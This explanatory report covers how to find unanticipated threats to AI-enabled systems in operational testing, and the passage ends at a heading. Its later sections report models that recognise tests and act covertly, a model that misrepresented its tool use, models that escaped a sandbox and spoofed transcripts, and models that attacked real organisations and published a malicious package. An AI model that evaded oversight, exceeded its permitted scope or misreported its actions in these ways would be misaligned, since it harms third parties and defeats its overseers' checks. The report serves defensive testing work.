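# Finding and Fixing Unanticipated Threats to AI-Enabled Systems in Operational Testing

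## What operational testing is and why it misses threats to learned systems

Operational testing is the trial of a complete system by its intended users under the conditions it will meet in service, including an opponent if it will face one. Armed forces have written most of the official guidance, but carmakers, aircraft builders, hospitals and companies that build software agents run trials with much the same purpose.

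An AI-enabled system is a complete system of hardware, software and users in which at least one function depends on artificial intelligence. A learned component usually performs this function, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A novel threat is an attack or operating condition that can make the system fail and that the test designers did not list.

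### Developmental and operational testing

In developmental testing, which comes first, engineers check the parts and then the assembled product against written specifications. These engineers are usually the developer's own or people working beside them. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a US National Academies report for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes how the Air Force divides the work. Developmental testers establish that an aircraft is safe to fly and meets the terms of its contract. Operational testers then establish whether representative crews can carry out a mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to combat.

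A developmental test of a drone camera that picks out vehicles on the ground might measure how many vehicles it finds in a set of labelled images. An operational test would put the camera on the drone, give the screen to an ordinary operator at the end of a shift, and let a second team hide its trucks under nets.

Aircraft have traditionally gone through the two kinds of testing in separate phases. A design that fails developmental testing returns to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. A design that passes both goes into service. The National Academies said this sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapons over some 70 years but concluded that it fails for AI. The sequence depends on having a finished product, whereas developers retrain a learned component whenever conditions change. The committee also thought it certain that models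 in service would encounter conditions missing from their original training data and behave in ways nobody had anticipated.

### Counterparts outside defence

The nearest civilian equivalent is the supervised road trial, in which an automated vehicle drives in ordinary traffic while a trained person sits ready to take over. The National Academies noted that some vehicle fleets selectively save sensor data when the AI and the driver disagree. This helps catch events that nobody predicted, but it misses hazards that the driver and the software both overlook, because they won't disagree about them.

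Road-vehicle engineers also have a standard for the problem, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022). It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that has no fault in the usual sense but is not good enough for the situation. In one of its examples, an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway, even though the hardware works and the program runs as written. In another, a system cannot handle a road sign so uncommon that it was left out of the specification.

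The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The difficult ones are both unknown and hazardous. Engineers often call these "unknown unsafe" scenarios, and *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the vehicle-development standards body ASAM, uses nearly that phrase. The 2022 text calls them "unknown hazardous", and the preceding draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), labelled them Area 3. According to ASAM's summary, the aim is to prove that the vehicle behaves safely in the known scenarios and to keep the likelihood of meeting an unknown, unsafe one sufficiently low. Engineers therefore do not have to find every such scenario, but they must estimate how much danger remains in the ones they have missed.

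ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate attacks. ISO addresses cybersecurity threats in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a carmaker can meet every requirement of ISO 21448 and still not know what an attacker could do to the vehicle's cameras.

### Why a learned component is harder to test than hand-written code

Some AI poses no special testing problem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets aside what it calls procedural AI, such as expert systems and conventional grammar checkers, in which people wrote the rules. For a tester, these systems are "just software", and standard methods apply.

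With hand-written code, a tester can read the rule and choose inputs near its limits. If a program must sound an alarm above 100 degrees, the tester tries 99, 100 and 101 and has good reason to expect 150 to behave like 101. A learned component has no such rule to read. Nobody has written down the correct output for every possible image, so the requirement is usually an average, such as finding 95 per cent of vehicles. A component can meet that requirement while missing every vehicle of one particular type. The tester also cannot safely assume that similar inputs will produce similar outputs. The Department of Defense lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Inspecting the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is of limited help, because vision models can have hundreds of millions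 of them and language models billions, and a single parameter generally has no plain meaning in terms of the task.

Results may also vary between runs. Some learned components choose partly at random among possible outputs, and even those that don't will receive slightly different sensor readings on each pass over the same ground. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems in the US military, warns that repeated training runs on the same data may produce different models. One successful run through a test scenario is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed, and test results for one model may not apply to another trained on the same data.

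Retraining can also make a system worse at tasks it used to do well. A programmer who corrects one rule can often show which other functions the change affects. Retraining adjusts parameters on which many outputs depend, so a model that has learned to recognise trucks in snow may have become worse at recognising them in sand, a loss testers call a regression. Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the version tested, and the Department of Defense considers the rapid pace of configuration changes a difficulty in addition to the technical ones.

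### Threats from an opponent and threats from the environment

Novel threats can come from an opponent or from the environment, and testers need different methods for each. In a well-known demonstration of the first kind, researchers altered stop signs so that an image classifier took them for speed-limit signs. The attack required access only to the sign, not to the vehicle's computer. Environmental threats arise without anyone intending harm. For example, a model whose training data include no images from below-freezing weather will be unreliable in such weather. Both examples appear in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force report.

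The National Academies committee, asked to consider examples of "AI corruption", found no standard definition of the term and wrote its own. Under that definition, an AI-enabled system is corrupted when "deliberate or unintentional manipulation" of its data, hardware or software makes its results missing, wrong or misleading; makes the system less usable or unusable; or reveals hidden information about how its developers trained or configured the AI. This covers both breaking into a server and heavy rain or fog that distorts what a sensor receives. However, the definition fits some environmental threats poorly. A camera may record a snow-covered road accurately, without any manipulation of the data, and the model may still fail because it has never seen snow. Such an input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the component's training data.

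In 2023, the National Academies committee was sceptical of the research on attacks because much of it assumed that the attacker had unimpeded access to the model. The committee thought this unlikely in practice, given the ordinary protections of a deployed Air Force system, and suggested that conventional weaknesses in software and networks might well be the larger danger. But it acknowledged in the same chapter that an opponent who manipulates the system's surroundings needs no access to the model, and that an attack developed on one model sometimes works on another, so the opponent can practise on a more accessible one. This caveat has probably become more important since, at least for systems built on commercial models, because anyone can try out attacks on the public versions.

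The National Academies committee was more critical of defences. Researchers had mostly tested them on benchmark datasets, which the committee considered inadequate for simulating an operational attack. Models that resisted attacks better often performed worse at their ordinary task, and nobody understood how much performance was lost for a given gain in resistance. Most importantly, the defences were designed to stop known attacks, and the committee found that such defences do not work against novel ones. A system's resistance to published attacks is therefore little evidence that it would resist others. The committee also thought that the effect of attacks on people and AI working together, which is what an operational test observes, was not well understood.

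### The data rules and scope of DoD Manual 5000.101

The US military's main instruction on the subject took effect on 9 December 2024. Its data rules address an old problem in machine learning, which is that a developer who has seen the test data can, without being dishonest, build a model that does well on that data but poorly on most other data.

The Department of Defense therefore separates data into four sets. Developers fit the model to the training data, which nobody may use to judge operational performance. They use validation data to check the learning and adjust its settings. Developers and testers share a test dataset so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Testers keep the fourth set, the independent test dataset, to themselves. It must not share any examples with the other three, and it should grow more comprehensive over time. It must represent operational conditions,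 allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and include out-of-distribution samples as well as familiar ones, to show how the model performs as conditions change. Testers may use real data, synthetic data or both.

These rules protect against a model that has merely memorised its examples. They do less against threats that are new to the testers as well as the model because, under the manual, the independent dataset draws on pre-existing scenarios, such as those that defence planners already use. That dataset may include a sandstorm that the training data lacks, but only if somebody thought of sandstorms. For conditions that nobody thought of, the more relevant rule is that testers must document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment. The joint test team must also record unexpected or emergent behaviour (patterns that arise from the interaction of parts and that nobody programmed)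 and use the issues it discovers to plan later tests. The manual has further rules for systems already in the field.

The Department of Defense focused the manual on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers, because it considered this the most mature area for operational testing. The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns a reward. The department promised to update the manual once procedures for these had matured. Test plans must still account for "hallucinations", even though these are a failing of generated content.

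No update to the manual had appeared by July 2026. The official list of the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name), *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes entries as late as 10 July 2026 and shows the manual with its original date and no change number. The 2025 developmental guidebook also left the testing of generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to future releases.

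The department has adopted AI without waiting for the guidance. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, counts 378 AI use cases across the department as of February 2026. The cases the auditors examined included agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. Two more commercial chatbots became available through the department's internal service in August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Meanwhile, the office that issued the manual has shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 a month later, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025.

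### Why rare faults escape

Even a well-designed test with independent data can miss a fault simply because the fault is rare. Suppose that it appears with probability p in any one trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. A single trial passes without the fault with probability 1 − p. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so all n trials pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is whatever remains:

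P(at least one appearance) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault occurs once in 1,000 trials on average, testers who run 500 trials have about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^500) of seeing it at least once. They would need 693 trials for an even chance and 2,995 for a 95 per cent chance.

| Probability of the fault per trial | 100 trials | 500 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
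| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

Live trials with real crews are expensive, so a programme may be able to run hundreds but not thousands. Once in service, 200 vehicles that each perform the same task 50 times a day complete 10,000 runs daily. A fault that occurs in about one of every 1,000 runs would then appear about ten times a day, even though it would probably not have appeared in 500 trials.

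The formula also overstates the chance that testing will find a fault. It gives the probability that the fault appears, but testers may not notice it, because a wrong answer from a learned component can look exactly like a right one. It assumes that runs are independent, which 500 runs on one range in one week of fine weather are not. It also assumes that p is the same in the test as in service. If the range never freezes, a fault that needs ice has probability zero there, and more runs will not reveal it. Retraining can change p as well, so trials of last month's model may be weak evidence about the current one.

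With an opponent, p depends on the opponent's choices rather than on the conditions. An attacker who has found the one alteration in 10,000 that fools a classifier will use it every time. The extreme case is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Random trials will almost never contain the trigger, and the National Academies judged it intractable to test against all possible triggers. For backdoors that degrade performance, they recommended simulating a backdoor attack to make the model fail and checking whether a separate monitor detects the failure.

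## Planning a test that can reveal unlisted threats

Testers can prepare for threats that nobody has thought of by deciding in advance where surprises are likely to come from, reserving time to look for them, and recording enough data to study the ones they find. Much of this work has to start early. The Department of Defense wants its developmental testers involved from the beginning of a project, partly because developers keep refining a learned component and partly so that testers can object to requirements that could not practically be tested.

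### Mapping the attack surface

A system's attack surface is every point where an opponent could influence it. For ordinary software, these are mostly network connections and input fields. An AI-enabled system has more, because an opponent can also act through the scene in front of a sensor or data that the developer collected years before the test.

Testers can draw the map by following information through the system until it reaches the person who acts on it. At each point they ask who could alter the information, what access that would take, and how anyone would notice. For the drone camera that picks out vehicles on the ground, the result might look like this:

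| Part of the system | Access an opponent needs | Possible effect | What testers need in order to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Presence in the scene | The camera misses or mislabels vehicles | Raw images and the true position of every vehicle |
| Training data | A way to add to or alter a data source | A backdoor, or poor results on one vehicle type | A record of where each batch of data came from |
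| Model | A copy of the model, or many chances to query it | The opponent can rehearse attacks in private | The exact model version and a log of queries |
| Surrounding software | Network access, or a compromised supplier | Late or altered results from a sound model | Data captured on both sides of each component |
| Operators | A way to mislead or overload them | They ignore a correct warning or believe a false one | Screen recordings and a log of decisions |

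Gaps in the last column need attention before anyone flies. If nobody can establish where a tenth of the training images came from, testers cannot rule out a backdoor and have reason to look harder at whatever those images depict. An opponent can also attack two parts of the system at once, for example by slowing the video link so that the operator has less time to question a wrong label. For a software agent, the table needs another row for each tool the agent can use and each source of text it reads, since anyone who can write to that source can try to give the agent instructions.

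### Describing the operating envelope

The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Requirements often describe it with a phrase such as "day and night, in all weather", which is too vague to test. Testers break it down into factors, the things that vary, and levels, the values each factor can take.

A test of the drone might vary eight factors with three levels each: light (day, dusk, night), weather (clear, rain, fog), ground (sand, grass, snow), height (low, medium, high), vehicle (car, truck, tank), concealment (none, branches, nets), video link (good, delayed, intermittent) and the operator's shift (start, middle, end). The video link and the shift are unrelated to the camera, but they belong in an operational test because the system includes the operator, who may be tired or have a poor picture.

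Any such list simplifies. For example, "fog" covers everything from haze to a visibility of 20 metres, and the camera may fail somewhere in between. A few levels just outside the operating envelope are also worth including, because crews will eventually operate there.

### Choosing the planned runs

Design of experiments is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing test runs so that the results separate the effect of one factor from that of another. A tester who starts from a standard flight and changes one factor at a time will measure the effect of fog by day and of darkness in clear air, but will never test the camera in fog at night. Suppose the camera finds 95 per cent of vehicles on a clear day, 90 per cent in daytime fog and 88 per cent on a clear night. Adding the two losses predicts 83 per cent for fog at night. If the true figure is 40 per cent, the factors interact, meaning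 that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Testers can detect an interaction only if some runs vary the factors together.

Designers of experiments also put the runs in random order and repeat some of them. If the team flies all its fog runs in the first week and all its clear runs in the second, a software update between the two weeks will look like an effect of fog. Random order gives some protection even against factors that nobody listed, because it makes them less likely to change along with a listed one. When a repeated run gives a very different result under supposedly identical conditions, the cause may be chance, but it may also be a factor missing from the list.

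Eight factors at three levels give 3^8, or 6,561, combinations. At 20 minutes a run, flying them all would take 2,187 hours. Testers can use combinatorial testing to reduce the number of runs because many failures need only a few conditions to coincide. It covers every combination of levels within each small group of factors, most often pairs. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, give the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. They also explain why testers cannot simply borrow the coverage measure used for life-critical aviation software, which tracks the conditions and decisions in the code that the tests exercise. A neural network's behaviour depends on its inputs, so a test can exercise all the code and still reveal little about how the network responds to rare inputs.

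A covering array is a set of runs that includes every pair of levels from different inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example with four inputs that have two levels each. Testing every combination would take 16 runs, but five well-chosen runs include all four pairs of levels for any two inputs.

The drone's eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 252 combinations to cover. Fifteen runs are enough. If the levels are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the nine runs 0000, 0111, 0222, 1012, 1120, 1201, 2021, 2102 and 2210 cover every combination for each pair among the first four factors. The fifth factor then copies the first, the sixth copies the second, and so on. With the copies added, the nine runs cover everything except the combinations in which a factor and its copy have different levels. Six more runs cover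 those. In each, the first four factors all take one level and the last four all take another, with one run for each of the six ordered choices of two different levels. Shorter arrays may exist, but any array needs at least nine runs because two three-level factors already have nine combinations.

Running 15 tests instead of 6,561 saves a great deal of work but leaves many three-factor combinations untested. There are 1,512 ways to combine the levels of three factors, and each run contains 56 of them, so 15 runs cover at most 840. Fog, darkness and nets together could easily be among the 672 or more that never occur, and the test would then miss a failure that needs all three. One successful run per pair also gives little evidence of reliability. Testers who want to measure reliability must repeat runs, so a covering array is better thought of as a quick first sweep.

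### Comparing the training data with the envelope

The same counting can show where a model's training data are thin. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defined a coverage measure for comparing two datasets. Let E be the set of level pairs in the operating envelope and T the set of level pairs that appear in the training data. The share of the envelope missing from the training data is then:

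missing share = (number of pairs in E but not in T) / (number of pairs in E)

Six of the drone's factors are visible in an image, and these give 135 level pairs. If the training images contain 108 of them, 27 (20 per cent) are missing. The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage because testers can fly those conditions first. Lanus and Freeman later extended the approach to systems in use in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (2025), to study how a model might perform outside its envelope and how to tell when it is leaving that envelope.

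A single foggy image counts for as much as 10,000 in this measure, so a pair can be present in the data without the model having learned much from it. The measure also works only if someone has recorded the weather, ground and other factors for every image. The more serious weakness is that it misses factors nobody listed. Burning vehicles produce smoke, for example, but smoke is not among the eight factors, so the training data could score 100 per cent without containing one smoky image. Testers can reduce this problem a little by giving each factor an "other" level and requiring a written note whenever someone uses it. If many of these notes mention smoke, testers have good reason to add it as a factor.

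### Dividing the budget between planned and open runs

Planned runs follow the design and measure performance. In open runs, testers follow their suspicions by repeating an odd result, trying a condition outside the design, or letting the opposing team improvise. There is no standard ratio between the two, but testers can calculate how much precision they lose by replacing planned runs with open ones. If a system succeeds in about 95 per cent of n independent runs, the usual margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / n). That is 2.5 percentage points either way with 300 planned runs, 2.8 with 240, and 3.5 with 150. A programme that gives a fifth of its 300 runs to open exploration therefore loses very little precision in its overall result.

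The loss is greater when a decision depends on each condition separately. If 300 runs are spread over 15 conditions, each condition gets 20, and giving half of those to the open share leaves ten. A small open share also makes sense when a contract sets a pass mark, when the purpose is to compare a new version with an old one, or when the system has a long and well-documented record in service. A larger share is justified if the system is new, the opponent is capable and adaptable, or the map of the attack surface has many gaps. Holding back part of the open share until the planned runs are over is sensible, because many of the leads will come from those runs.

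Testers should keep the two sets of results apart because they choose open runs where failure seems likely, and difficult cases can be a misleading guide to how often failures occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. In it, researchers at OpenAI tried to predict whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. Among kinds whose frequency changed by at least half, prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before gave the right direction 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while a representative sample of real conversations gave the right direction 92 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that even a large representative sample can miss rare failures.

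### Recognising a wrong result when no correct answer is on file

On an instrumented range, a satellite-navigation receiver on each truck records the truck's position, which testers can use to check the camera's answer. Open runs may have no such record. Software testers call the lack of a known right answer the oracle problem, and they have several partial solutions.

Testers can change the input in a way that should not change the answer. A truck is still a truck when the image is mirrored or slightly brightened, so if the label changes, at least one of the two labels is wrong, and the tester does not need to know which. Testers can also look for impossible results, such as a truck that moves two kilometres between consecutive frames, or compare the system's output with that of a thermal camera or a separately developed model. Disagreement can reveal an error, though two models trained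 on similar data may make the same mistakes.

Testers need human reviewers to find errors that automatic checks miss. Reviewers should judge each case before seeing the system's answer, which might otherwise sway them. They should also examine a random sample of runs in which nothing seemed wrong, because automatic checks catch only the kinds of error that someone anticipated.

A system can reach the right answer by behaving in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.1 was using a web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A tester who checked only the final number would have had no reason to object. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and report that it was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the releases they studied.

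### What to log

A surprise that testers cannot reconstruct is of little use to the engineers who have to fix it. Since nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter, the log should include more than the planned analysis needs:

- the exact version of the model and software, all settings, and any random seeds;
- sensor data before processing, together with the model's outputs and confidence scores;
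- what the operators saw, what they did and when;
- network traffic and, for agents, every tool call and its result;
- conditions outside the design, such as temperature, dust and recent maintenance.

All of this needs a common clock. Testers cannot detect a half-second delay between the camera and the operator's screen if the clocks behind the two logs differ by a second.

Testers also need at least one record that the system under test cannot write to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigated the incident, and 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Investigators could check transcripts against network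 traffic captured by a separate machine.

### Shadow running and replay

In shadow running, a system receives live data and produces its outputs, but nobody acts on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. The software records predictions from incoming patient data, but clinicians do not see the predictions and treat patients as usual. Investigators later compare the predictions with what happened. Shadow running is a relatively safe way to expose a system to conditions its designers did not list, such as a new scanner or a laboratory that reports results in different units.

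A silent trial cannot show how clinicians would respond to the software, which is much of what an operational test is for. The patient's later outcome may also be a poor standard for judging the software's predictions. If the software predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and the staff notice the same signs and treat her in time, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. Shadow running in vehicles has a similar limit. If the driver turns right where the software would have turned left, the sensors record only the driver's route from then on.

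Williams and colleagues used recorded data in a similar way. They took real ChatGPT conversations with personal identifiers removed, cut each off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They found in retrospect that their automated audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out.

The forecasts of frequency were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay did no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It was more useful for the kinds whose rates changed substantially.

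Replay is harder with agents because their actions change files and reach other computers. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, then asked another model to tell the imitation from the real record. At first, it mistook the imitation for the real record 11.6 per cent of the time. That rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

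### Language models that recognise tests

Realism also matters because some language models can tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could classify transcripts as one or the other, using 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Needham and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, but their transcripts were too different for a direct comparison. Within each closed-source family the newest model tested did best, so models released since probably do better still.

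The tests in common use are easy to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, against 5.38 per cent of those from real traffic. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations were much closer to real traffic, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic on all three of the study's measures of test awareness.

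Testers cannot rely on a model's responses to show whether it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models with public parameters. In every model, at least one layer carried a signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign that the model had detected a test. The internal signal was also almost useless for predicting which responses would mention a test.

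Whether recognition changes behaviour is less clear. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced it. A test of those models would therefore have made them look safer than they were. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test, and found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed explicit remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. This result covers only written reasoning,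 so awareness of a test that models don't write down could still affect their behaviour.

Because the evidence is mixed, a test planner cannot apply a fixed correction to the results. If a system can easily recognise a test, a pass is weaker evidence about its behaviour in service, but how much weaker is unknown. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A less drastic option is to measure how recognisable the test is, publish that figure with the results, and include replayed real inputs wherever possible. Li and colleagues recommend the first two steps as standard practice.

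### When models took real systems for a test

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that some of them had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must enter a fictional target's system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

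*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million stored transcripts and found no other case as serious.

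The incident that most concerned the company involved Claude Mythos 5. The model found instructions in the fictional environment to install a software package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into that company's infrastructure. In another incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, and each time it continued after recognising that the system was real.

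Anthropic's explanation changed between the two reports. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been given false information and their written reasoning referred to a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

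These threats were novel because Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true here, so their behaviour on a real network is hard to predict.

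### Isolation checks

Before the incidents, Anthropic relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to contain models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the checks Anthropic now asks of outside partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The environment should connect only to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and with the internet disconnected, ideally from inside a second sealed environment.

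Testers must confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent that cannot reach its intended target tends to look for another. They should state in the prompt which targets and actions are permitted, using an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access"). A claim can turn out to be false, as it did here, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real. A monitor given the permitted scope should watch each run, alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes beyond that scope. Access rules for human red teams serve a similar purpose.

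Tests that need a live internet connection can't be run in a sealed environment. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own cybersecurity tests, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. When tests of unreleased models need such access, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope.

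## Searching for operating conditions that cause failure

Testers choose the conditions in a planned run, but they can also have a program run the system thousands of times, usually in a simulator, to search for conditions in which it fails. The program can test far more combinations than crews could fly. For example, it could try fog, darkness and nets together, a combination that a 15-run covering array may well leave out.

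### Fuzz, differential and metamorphic testing

In fuzz testing, a program called a fuzzer sends a system many unexpected inputs. It starts with valid inputs, known as seeds, alters them at random and runs the system on each altered version. If an input makes the software run code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. The method requires a system that can run quickly and unattended, and a clear sign of failure, usually a crash, so it is well suited to the ordinary software around a learned component. On the drone that picks out vehicles, a fuzzer might cut video frames short, send them out of order or report an altitude of minus 4,000 metres.

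Learned components rarely crash. An image classifier will label any image, even pure noise, so the fuzzer needs guidance other than crashes. *RobOT* (2021) briefly describes DeepHunter, a neural network fuzzer guided by measures of which artificial neurons an input activates. These measures can show that an input is new to the network, but the tester still has to find out whether the output is wrong.

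Differential testing avoids this problem by comparing the system's output with that of a separately developed model. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) automated the search for inputs on which similar systems disagree. The program starts with an image on which several neural networks agree. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect each network's output, then alters the image to make one network less confident in the shared answer while the others stay confident. It also favours alterations that activate previously inactive neurons. The program repeats this until the networks disagree. Testers can keep the images realistic by limiting the allowed changes, for example to lighting only.

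Pei and colleagues tried this on 15 networks trained on five datasets, including road scenes, photographs and malware. They found thousands of errors, averaging about one a second on an ordinary laptop. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the same image was slightly darker. The method needs at least two comparable systems and, in this form, access to their internal workings. An operational tester may have only one system, supplied without that access.

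Metamorphic testing, as in the earlier example of the mirrored or brightened truck, needs only one system. The change to the input may even alter the correct answer, as long as the tester knows how the answer should change. For example, mirroring the road should reverse a car's steering angle. Light fog should not affect steering, so a program can add it to thousands of recorded scenes and flag those in which the steering changes by more than, say, two degrees.

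Choosing a valid rule is the hard part. A good driver slows down in thick fog, so a test that required an unchanged speed would report correct behaviour as a fault. Testers therefore have to limit how much fog the program adds, and people should check a sample of the altered scenes. A system can also pass despite missing a parked truck, as long as it misses the truck both with and without fog, because the test only checks whether its answer changes.

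### Adaptive stress testing

Many accidents develop over several seconds as small disturbances add up. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences of disturbances in a simulator. A search algorithm controls the disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles, while the system under test responds as it normally would.

An algorithm with complete control over the traffic can almost always cause a crash, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. Engineers learn little from that. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore reward the algorithm for reaching a failure by the likeliest route it can find. The reward at each step is:

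- R_E, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d, if the run ends without one;
- log p(x | s), at every step before the end.

Here R_E is a fixed, nonnegative bonus, and d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure. The algorithm chooses disturbance x when the simulator is in state s, and p(x | s) is the probability density of x in that state. The miss distance helps early in the search, before any run has failed, because the algorithm can use it to distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run.

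The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, but a learning algorithm maximises a sum. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If two gusts, each with a probability of 0.1, bring the drone down, their logarithms add up to −4.6. If a freak gust with a probability of 0.001 followed by an ordinary one with a probability of 0.5 also brings it down, the total is −7.6. Both runs earn the same bonus, so the first scores higher. But the gap between the bonus and the penalty must be large enough, or the algorithm will score higher by choosing calm, likely weather in which nothing goes wrong.

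Suppliers often deliver a simulator or a system as a sealed program that does not reveal its internal state. Lee and colleagues deal with this by controlling only the simulator's random seed, the number from which it generates its "random" events. (This kind of seed has nothing to do with a fuzzer's.) The search, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, then works as follows:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed initial state.
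2. At each step, the algorithm either draws a new seed or reuses the one with the best score. The score is the average reward that followed the seed earlier, plus a bonus for seeds it has rarely tried.
3. When the run reaches a point that the algorithm has not visited before, random seeds complete the run.
4. The algorithm uses the run's total reward to update the scores along the path, and then starts again.

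The result is a list of seeds that reproduces the best run exactly, which greatly helps engineers study the failure.

### The ACAS X study

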